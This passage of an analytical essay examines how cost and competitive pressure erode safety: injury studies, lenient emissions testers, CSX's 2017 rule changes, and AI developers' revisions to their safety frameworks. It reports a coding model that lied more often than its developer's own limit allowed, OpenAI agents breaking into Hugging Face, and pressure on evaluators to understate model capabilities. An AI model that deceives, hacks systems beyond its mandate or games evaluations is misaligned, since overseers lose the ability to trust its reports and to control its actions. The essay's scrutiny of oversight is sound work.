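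Later research found a similar effect from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Qian, Crilly and colleagues reported in 2023 that injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies under pressure from short sellers.

### Buyouts and analysts

When a private equity firm buys a listed company, it usually pays with a lot of borrowed money, and the company no longer has to meet analysts' forecasts. The extra debt should lead to more injuries if Cohn and Wardlaw are right, but removing the pressure to meet forecasts should lead to fewer.

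*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compares the workplaces of listed US companies bought out between 1997 and 2007 with others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent more at the bought-out companies' workplaces than at the others. The decline began in the second year, about when one would expect changes in working methods to have an effect. Surprise inspections also found serious violations 22 to 29 percent less often, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

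The decline was smaller when the buyout involved more debt, as Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier work would predict. It was larger at companies that many analysts had followed, which suggests relief from short-term pressure helped. Cohn and colleagues consider that explanation speculative, and executives they interviewed also credited closer monitoring and a return to the company's core business. The buyouts cut jobs, but mainly at workplaces with low injury rates. An owner can evidently make work safer while cutting costs, though this may depend on which jobs are cut. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* also found no evidence that buyouts harmed the health of the 56,000 Dutch employees it covers, although they lost income and jobs.

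In a draft covering 1,856 firms, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) found that firms at the 75th percentile for analyst coverage had 16.4 percent fewer injuries than firms at the 25th. They argue that analysts watch managers and ask about safety because accidents cost shareholders money. This doesn't contradict Caskey and Ozel, because a firm could benefit from being watched and still cut corners in a quarter when its earnings are a cent short of analysts' forecasts.

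Firms followed by many analysts may simply be better run, so Bradley and colleagues also looked at firms that lost analysts because brokerages had closed or merged. Injury rates at those firms were 33.2 percent higher than at similar firms, a surprisingly large effect. Abdulsalam's *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?* also used brokerage mergers but found that companies treated their employees better after losing analysts. Employee treatment covers more than injuries, but the two results are hard to reconcile, and it is unclear whether analysts make firms safer overall.

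### Whether unsafe firms pay for it

If injuries cost a company enough, its competitors should eventually drive it out of business. Cohn and Wardlaw found some support for this. After a firm's injury rate rose by one standard deviation, its market value relative to its assets was 6.1 percent lower. They estimated the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury.

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years and measured safety by claims for disabling injuries, according to Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity*. Safer organizations were less likely to survive and lasted for less time. The organizations with the best prospects gained the most from being unsafe.

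This result is worrying for anyone who expects markets to reward safety, but it may not mean that neglecting safety helps a business survive. The researchers could not explain why businesses with claims survived more often, according to *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020). Growing businesses tend to have more injuries because their staff are inexperienced and their workloads are heavy, while failing ones may have few injuries because they have little work. Most of the Oregon organizations must also have been much smaller than the listed firms that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, and small businesses may find it harder to afford good safety equipment.

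### Competition among emissions testers

The injury studies are mostly about cash shortages and pressure from investors. The best evidence on pressure from rivals comes from companies that sell safety checks. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers want to pass, and those whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that loses a driver also loses repair work that can be worth over $2,000 a year.

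*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York garages. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, a garage passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

Bennett and colleagues made two further comparisons to check whether garages in crowded areas simply saw cleaner cars, and both results point to cheating instead. First, some organizations, such as city governments and universities, ran garages that tested only their own vehicles, and these did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Second, competition made garages more lenient with older cars but had almost no effect on how they treated cars from 2001 or later, for which stricter rules make it harder to cheat by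 erasing fault codes.

But competition explains only part of the leniency. Earlier studies of an older test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Even a garage with no rivals nearby may want to please a regular customer. Stricter limits may not help much. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that after one state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

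A commercial evaluator of AI models would be in a similar position to these garages if developers could choose, pay and replace it. It might be under even more pressure, since it would have only a handful of possible customers. A nonprofit such as METR has less reason to compete for business, but it still needs developers to give it access. The garages' behavior with newer cars suggests that making the test harder to manipulate could help. This is difficult for AI because evaluators have to keep changing their tests as models improve, which requires judgment.

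### Rare harm to outsiders

The injury studies measure frequent harm to a company's own workers, whereas the most feared AI disasters would be rare and would mostly harm outsiders. A company bears some of the cost when its workers get hurt, through insurance, lost work and the higher wages that people expect for dangerous jobs. It may bear much less of the cost when outsiders get hurt. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between forecasts and injuries where injuries cost firms more, so cost pressure might do more damage when the victims are outsiders.

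There is some evidence that financial pressure does harm people outside the company. Thomas, Yao and colleagues reported in 2022 that US firms released 15 percent more toxic material when they were close to missing or beating their forecasts, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Carmakers facing fiercer competition cheated more on emissions, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two airline studies, by Rose and by Dionne and colleagues, in which serious accidents were more likely when operating margins were low.

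Coal mining offers the closest evidence on rare accidents. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed US mines as they moved between private and publicly traded owners. Mines produced 13.2 percent more coal per hour of work under publicly traded owners. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 percent, but those they thought most likely to cause one showed no sign of increasing. Deaths also rose, roughly fourfold relative to the average. These changes were concentrated in years when coal prices were falling and managers were presumably under the most pressure to show results.

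Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* that listed firms had fewer injuries than similar private firms, and attributed this to closer attention from the media and regulators. Both findings could be true. Listed firms may prevent the ordinary injuries that outsiders notice while taking more of the risks that seldom cause an accident. If so, a company's falling injury rate is poor evidence that it has become less likely to have a disaster.

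This possibility matters for AI developers because their most important safeguards are against events that may never happen. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have quarterly forecasts to meet after their planned stock market listings. Most of these studies find moderate effects, around 5 to 15 percent, and nobody knows whether a similar figure would apply to AI. Counting disasters would not answer that question. If each of five developers had a 2 percent chance of a disaster every year, and cost pressure raised that risk by a tenth, there would be about one extra disaster per century. Researchers have a better chance of detecting the effect of cost pressure in the developers' rules, staffing and tests.

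## The operating rules CSX changed in 2017

E. Hunter Harrison, who developed precision scheduled railroading, became chief executive of CSX in March 2017. By mid-July, the railroad had changed four rules for its train crews. Reporters obtained or described the notices, so outsiders can compare the old and new versions of each rule.

### Stepping on and off moving cars

When a crew sorts freight cars in a yard, which railroaders call switching, the conductor often rides on the outside of a car. A conductor who steps off while the car is moving can trip and fall under the wheels. The strain on knees and hips also adds up over a career. In a 2018 discussion thread, *CSX hires consultant to improve safety*, one railroader thought that bans on stepping off moving cars came about more because of joint damage, for which a railroad can be liable, than because of sudden injuries.

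CSX's old rule made employees stay on equipment until it stopped. From March 14, they could step on and off at up to 4 mph, a walking pace (Gunnoe, 2017, *CSX conductors can now step on and off moving equipment*). A supervisor first had to confirm that they could do it properly. Employees also had to scan the area for obstacles, stay clear of adjacent tracks, keep three points of contact with the car and check their footing on the bottom step.

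The change probably saved a good deal of time. One reader of Gunnoe's article described stopping an 8,500-foot train so that the conductor could get off, then moving it forward another ten cars. Another recalled that a supervisor at Conrail, a different railroad, had predicted a similar ban would slow switching by 40 percent. That figure is a secondhand forecast, but nobody in the discussion disputed that the old rule slowed work down.

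Most of the readers who commented welcomed the change, and several had worked on railroads for decades. One said he had stepped off at more than 15 mph and never fallen in 39 years. These accounts are weak evidence of safety. NASA flew 24 shuttle missions safely before Challenger, and workers who were badly hurt may have left the industry. But CSX's new rule was not unusual. Norfolk Southern's *Safety and General Conduct Rules* (2023) let trained employees board equipment moving at about 2 to 3 mph, but only in yards and terminals and only if they tell the engineer by radio before and after.

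### Naps

Freight crews work at all hours, and a train can wait more than an hour in a siding for another to pass. For more than two decades, CSX had let crews nap during these waits, according to Fox Business' *No More Naps on the Railroad, Says New CSX Boss*. One person could sleep for up to 45 minutes if the train had stopped, no crew member was on the ground and someone else stayed at the controls. In April, CSX issued a half-page bulletin banning all sleep on duty.

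CSX argued that more regular schedules would let employees plan their sleep at home, and that people are safer when they stay fully engaged in their work. It also said that safety had not slipped since April, but that covered only three months. The argument about sleep depends on trains running on schedule, and CSX had serious service problems that summer.

BNSF, Kansas City Southern, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific allowed naps under certain conditions. Canadian National and Canadian Pacific, which Harrison had previously run, did not. Union Pacific pointed to a NASA study in which airline pilots were much more alert after a planned 40-minute nap. The National Transportation Safety Board found that fatigue caused or contributed to nearly 20 percent of the railway accidents it investigated between 2001 and 2012.

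The ban on naps can't have saved much time, because crews could nap only when their train was stopped. Norfolk Southern said its own nap policy had no effect on productivity. The ban may also have removed a protection, since the old rule kept one person awake at the controls while the other slept. Under the new rule, two tired people could accidentally fall asleep at the same time.

### Three-step protection and brake sticks

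Conductors go between cars to connect air hoses or align couplers, and if the train moves, it can crush them. Under three-step protection, the engineer applied the brakes on the locomotive and the cars, put the reverser (the lever that selects forward or backward) in neutral, and opened the generator field switch, which cuts power to the motors that turn the wheels. On June 27, CSX told its crews that it had deleted the procedure. *CSX abolishes several operating rules* (Gunnoe, 2017) reported that the engineer now only had to promise by radio not to move the train until the conductor had finished.

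This saved a few seconds each time. An engineer at a Class I railroad commented that he went through the steps all day without giving them much thought. If the steps take ten seconds and a crew does them 20 times a shift, they take a little over three minutes in total. Saving that time may not have sped up any trains. Schanoes pointed out in *Hedge funds and good railroading don't compute* that CSX's yards were full of cars from other yards that Harrison had closed, and that trains were queuing on the main line to get in. Another reader commented that managers scolded some crew members for continuing to use the old term over the radio.

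In July, CSX banned brake sticks. A brake stick is a pole that lets a conductor work a freight car's hand brake from the ground. The hand brake is often a wheel mounted high on the end of the car. Without a brake stick, the conductor has to climb the side ladder, cross to the end of the car and stand with one foot on a ladder rung and the other on a small platform while turning the wheel. Conductors can fall while doing this.

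Gunnoe's sources said brake sticks were often hard to find and managers may have seen the search as a waste of time. But climbing takes time too, and one commenter thought the sticks were quicker. A retired yard worker who supported the ban said the sticks had caused shoulder injuries. So it is unclear whether the ban saved time or made the work more dangerous overall. Norfolk Southern lets trained employees decide whether to use a stick, depending on the equipment and the weather. CSX could have done the same and saved the time spent searching.

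CSX's spokesman told Gunnoe that the company was changing its operating rules "to improve safety, efficiency and service to customers" as part of a comprehensive review. He gave no separate reason for deleting three-step protection or banning brake sticks. Most comments on Gunnoe's July article were hostile, while most on the March article were friendly. Online commenters are not a representative sample of railroaders, but these evidently didn't oppose every change Harrison made.

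It is unclear whether CSX later reversed any of the four changes. Someone asked in the *CSX hires consultant to improve safety* thread in May 2018, but nobody answered. Unnamed sources in Trains' *CSX Transportation safety record comes under scrutiny as accident, injury rates rise* said that the regulator, FRA, believed by then that the rapid pace of change at CSX, including changes to operating rules, had increased the risk of accidents. CSX replied that safety remained its top priority and that the new strategy would make the railroad safer. Harrison had made similar management and operational changes at Canadian Pacific, which kept the industry's lowest train accident rate. CSX's accident rate rose in 2017, but it had been rising since 2013, and nobody has isolated the effect of these four rules.

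### What a count of rules misses

The four changes at CSX did not reduce the number of rules, so simply counting rules would not reveal drift there. The table counts each separate requirement that the news reports describe.

| Change | Requirements before | Requirements after |
|---|---|---|
| Moving equipment | 1: stay on until it stops | 6: a speed limit, a supervisor's approval and four precautions |
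| Naps | 5: train stopped, nobody on the ground, one sleeper at a time, someone at the controls, 45 minutes at most | 1: no sleeping |
| Three-step protection | 3: brakes, reverser, generator field switch | 1: a radio message |
| Brake sticks | 0 | 1: no brake sticks |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

One reader wrote that CSX had previously required crews to use brake sticks. If so, the total fell from ten to nine, which is still too small a drop to be much of a warning. Counting only outright bans would even make CSX look stricter, because those rose from one to two. But crews lost a physical safeguard against a moving train, naps that may have made them more alert, and a tool that kept them on the ground.

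Counting rules also gives each one the same weight. In Norfolk Southern's rulebook, the ban on employees putting household trash in company bins counts as much as the ban on boarding equipment that is moving too fast, though only the second is likely to save anyone's life.

What a railroad allows can also differ from its rulebook. Schanoes noted that Canadian Pacific was one of the railroads that share the General Code of Operating Rules, which permits naps under certain conditions. Yet Canadian Pacific told reporters that it prohibited naps, so anyone who counted rules in the shared book would have gotten its policy wrong.

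Economists have counted restrictions on a much larger scale to study federal regulation. *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin*, a 2026 essay, describes research by its author with Bentley Coffey and Pietro Peretto on 50 years of federal restrictions on freight transport. More restrictions were associated with lower productivity of labor, fuel and capital on railroads. In the researchers' simulations, a 5 percent increase in restrictions raised railroads' unit costs by 2.3 percent and cut their output by 4.1 percent in the first year. The essay argues that these effects harm safety by leaving railroads less money for better track, newer equipment and devices that detect defects.

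A count of federal restrictions makes more sense for this purpose, since even a useless rule can cost money. But the research measures productivity, and the essay makes its own argument for extending the findings to safety. It cites the period after Congress partly deregulated the railroads' business in 1980. Accidents on the major railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013 while freight traffic roughly doubled, a drop of about 90 percent per ton-mile. This is good evidence that railroads can become safer as they become more efficient, but because the 1980 reform was economic, it provides little evidence about what happens when a railroad drops a safety rule. Three-step protection was also CSX's own rule, so a count of federal restrictions would not have changed when CSX dropped it, and the money saved on a few seconds of an engineer's time would not have bought much new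 track.

### When dropping a rule helps

Some safety researchers think companies should remove more rules. Hale and Borys argue that removing useless rules can help, as do Rae and co-authors, who call safety work that does nothing to make operations safer "safety clutter." Useless rules take up time and attention, and people who learn to ignore them may start ignoring useful ones. The retired yard worker who disliked brake sticks made a similar point when he wrote that nobody can make a rule for every situation.

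A rule can also create a hazard. After a trainee died in Baltimore, NTSB's *CSX Transportation Conductor Trainee Fatality* (2025) found that railroads' rules for riding on cars may force employees into unstable positions. One such rule is CSX's ban on using the bottom step over road crossings.

The clutter argument is fairly convincing for CSX's old rule on moving equipment. Following that rule took a lot of time, many experienced workers thought it did little for safety, and at least one other large railroad operated without a complete ban. The argument is much weaker for three-step protection, which took little time and protected workers from an obvious fatal hazard. A company removing clutter has to judge each rule separately, and so does anyone checking whether the company went too far.

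### A record of each change

A short record of each rule change would be a better measure than a count. It would list the hazard, the protection lost, what replaced it, the evidence offered and who approved the change. Some entries require judgment, so two people could fill in the record separately and compare their answers. The same record could cover changes to an AI developer's safety framework. The deletion of three-step protection can serve as an example.

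Moving equipment can crush a person standing between cars. In 1998, the railroad industry noticed a rise in deaths during switching. At FRA's request, railroads, unions and the agency formed the Switching Operations Fatality Analysis (SOFA) Working Group to study the deaths, according to an FRA safety advisory in the Federal Register (2011). The group agreed on its recommendations by consensus. The first was that employees should tell the engineer before going between cars, and the engineer should then apply the brakes, center the reverser and confirm both steps. CSX's three-step procedure added a step for the generator field switch.

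NTSB's *Unexpected Movement of Unsecured Equipment on Railroad Track* warns that cars can start to roll if an engineer accidentally touches the throttle, reverser or brakes. With the reverser in neutral and the generator field off, bumping the throttle does not drive the train. Engineers probably still braked a standing train without a rule telling them to, so the main protection lost was these two steps. Even the full procedure secured only the equipment attached to the locomotive. In at least two of the five recent deaths that the 2011 advisory describes, the equipment that moved was not attached to the victim's own locomotive.

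CSX kept the radio message, which has some value because in one of the five deaths, it seems that nobody had announced that an employee was going between the cars. Under the recommendation, the engineer reported having secured the train, but CSX's new rule required only a promise not to move it, which an engineer can forget or break by accident.

CSX said that its rule changes would improve safety, but its statement included no evidence that crews could do without three-step protection. The evidence for keeping it was decent but not conclusive. Deaths between equipment fell from 15 in 1992–2000 to 6 in 2001–2009. If the risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. Many railroads had similar procedures before the recommendation, and other things changed too, so three-step protection may explain only part of the decline. Schanoes,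 who opposed deleting it, also admitted that its effect was hard to prove.

*Switching Operations Fatality Analysis* (SOFA Working Group, 2004) reports that 47 of the 86 switching deaths up to October 1999, or 55 percent, involved at least one of the group's five recommendations. Afterwards the figure was 17 of 38, or 45 percent. The share fell, but a difference this size could easily be chance, so the figures don't establish whether the recommendations worked. Still, a railroad that wants to drop a precaution that takes seconds should have a reason to think it doesn't work, and uncertainty about how many lives it saves is not such a reason.

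Gunnoe's article doesn't name who approved the deletion or say whether CSX consulted its safety staff. CSX didn't need FRA's advance approval. In its 2011 advisory, FRA had asked railroads to review the working group's recommendation and had told managers to stop pressuring employees to hurry train movements, but the advisory wasn't binding. Although railroads, unions and FRA had agreed on the precaution together, CSX could drop it by issuing a notice to its crews.

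## Changes to AI developers' written safety commitments

An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework about as easily as CSX changed its operating rules. But developers publish their frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI list their changes, so outsiders don't have to rely on leaked notices. The major US AI companies also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would keep such frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies and violations of them.

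### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic wrote, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still promised that the company would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

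Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)), keeps this split. It commits Anthropic to delaying development and release in two situations:

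- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

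Neither situation covers a close race with a careless rival, where race models predict developers will be most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but leaves that decision to its judgment at the time. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Both commitments depend on what counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling is a high bar because progress compounds. If models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase, or two years' progress in one. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the definition by specifying that it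 would not count the threshold as met if AI tools merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Even so, Anthropic told investors in November that it may soon meet the definition.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the models were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. Second, politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and Anthropic no longer expected governments to act soon. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. A report from the research organization RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

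Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment to pause depends mostly on competitors. The company says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The ambiguity of the thresholds explains why they failed to persuade governments and other companies, but it is a weak reason for dropping the pause, because Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The difficulty of the safeguards isn't enough of a reason by itself either, because the pause was meant for the case in which safeguards couldn't keep up with the models.

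Anthropic also pointed to competition in comments to the press. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but its experience suggests that its commitments influence other companies. It credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months. If companies copy a strict policy, they may also copy a looser one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes outsiders who now expect safety efforts that wouldn't interfere much with business plans, and asks why anyone else should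 make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, Anthropic's board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic had met two of them by April 2026, including the launch of ambitious security research projects, according to its page of policy updates (2026).

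### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the original version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The next version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the levels "low" and "medium" and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI can release a model above either threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The old and new rules may be more similar than they seem, since a very capable model with good safeguards could present only a medium risk. But OpenAI said it dropped the two levels because they had played no part in its operations, which is an odd explanation given that "medium" had marked the limit for release.

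The same version added a "marginal risk" clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

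The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it lets the weakest rival set the minimum. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's scored 8. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could drop to just above 3. If another company then released one at 1, OpenAI could drop again. The condition on overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and a rival's careless release makes any further increase in risk look small. OpenAI's safeguards could therefore drift downward through adjustments that each look reasonable. The duty to acknowledge adjustments at least lets outsiders notice them.

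OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that other policies covered it. It moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information. But it added safeguards against misaligned models used inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, praises this addition and the clearer structure, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

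### Google DeepMind and Meta

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The published versions of Anthropic's commitments support the reviewers' conclusion. OpenAI's framework still requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so its commitment is better described as weakened than eliminated.

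The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is weaker. Axios doesn't describe the wording they changed or the reasons they gave, and the panel included prominent researchers who were already very worried about advanced AI. The panel's finding is a good reason to compare the versions, but it can't show whether competition caused the changes. Google's framework still requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (quoted in Gallagher).

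### Additions and losses

The table sorts the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI by what each did to the commitment, as one could for CSX's rules.

| Kind of change | Anthropic, 2024–2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; Risk Reports; public safety goals; outside review of some reports; notice of every redaction | Safeguards against misaligned models inside the company; research on models that hide abilities or undermine safeguards |
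| Removed | A promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Persuasion as a tracked danger |
| Weakened | Full testing every six months instead of three; no protection required against sophisticated insiders; unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Nuclear and radiological dangers, now only a subject for research |
| Made discretionary | Pausing when safeguards aren't ready, except in two situations | Keeping safeguards at full strength after a rival's careless release |
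| Clarified | What counts as doubling the pace of AI progress | Risk levels, by dropping "low" and "medium" |

Seven entries add a commitment, and eight remove one, weaken one or leave one to the company's discretion. These totals depend on how the entries are split and, like the count of CSX's rules, are a poor measure of safety.

Most of Anthropic's additions require the company to disclose something, while the biggest loss concerns what it must do. Disclosure can still affect behavior, because a manager may hesitate to weaken a safeguard if the company has to explain the change in its next Risk Report, and regulators or customers may respond to what they read. But describing a serious danger in a report doesn't oblige Anthropic to remove it. By contrast, OpenAI's new safeguards against misaligned models require action.

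The evidence that competition caused these changes varies a lot. Anthropic blames competition for the change to its pause commitment, and its remaining commitments explicitly depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is also explicitly about rivals. OpenAI gives "more frequent deployments" as one reason for relying on automated tests that scale, which shows pressure to move faster but doesn't prove that the pressure came from rivals. OpenAI attributes the faster releases to advances in how models reason.

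Another change is suspicious only because of its timing. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from the many users who might get around its safeguards. This explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the company had given it long before it had to meet the standard. The changes to commitments on persuasion and nuclear dangers have no clear link to competition.

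These open references to rivals seem to reflect a knowing trade-off more than the normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers came to believe that damaged O-rings were safe, whereas Anthropic states that it may go ahead even when the industry's overall risk is high, and promises to explain why. Penalties or shared rules might therefore change its behavior more than better information would.

### The case for honest revision

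Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defended the new one in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. On this view, people who thought the policy bound Anthropic had misread it. This is a fair defense against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the original commitment was weaker than it sounded.

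Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, also argued that if crossing a threshold forces a company to stop while its rivals continue, staff are under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But New York's emissions testers passed more dirty cars when failing them could lose the testers business, and a developer that tests its own models has far more to lose. A strict rule could therefore produce worse information about danger than a looser one.

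Letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would also relieve that pressure. This would keep the pause and make the measurement more trustworthy, but it would not solve the problem of rivals who continue while the company pauses. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports Anthropic's change only in combination with the argument about competition.

Revising a commitment openly and in advance is better than breaking it quietly. Anthropic says it chose not to define its higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. But if a company revises each commitment before keeping it becomes expensive, the commitments never constrain the company. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient,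 because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

Companies sometimes accept expense or delay for safety, though. Anthropic built filters against biological and chemical misuse to meet its ASL-3 standard. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to publicly slow a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

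### Commitments that developers may not have kept

In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways in which it had fallen short of its first safety policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to ensure that a model at six times the scale would still fall short of the danger threshold.

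Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also loosened two of the rules it had failed to meet, extending the three-month interval to six months and dropping the fixed margin. NASA and Thiokol likewise raised the amount of O-ring damage they accepted after finding more of it. Anthropic had better reasons than a run of good luck, since its staff had found that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could predict the margin confidently. But missing a deadline by three days doesn't by itself justify extending it by three months. Anthropic also tightened its procedures by starting to track the gaps in its testing techniques.

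The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of the company's framework. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 and treated it as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such models. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

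The framework partly supports this reading, because its description of the danger mentions long-range autonomy. But the requirement, in the next column of the same table, has no such condition. A careful company would also have assumed that a model had any ability it couldn't rule out. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

Google's case is harder to judge. On February 12, 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the release was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety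 documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, Google may have done the tests its framework required, but it misdescribed the model and left users without the relevant documentation until then.

xAI's framework contained an unusually precise limit. The company would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing the limit in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That exception is hard to defend, because coding models often act with little supervision, and dishonesty is arguably more dangerous there. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit.

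OpenAI faced a more important test with Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Some Astra training was continuing under stricter security, while other work remained on hold.

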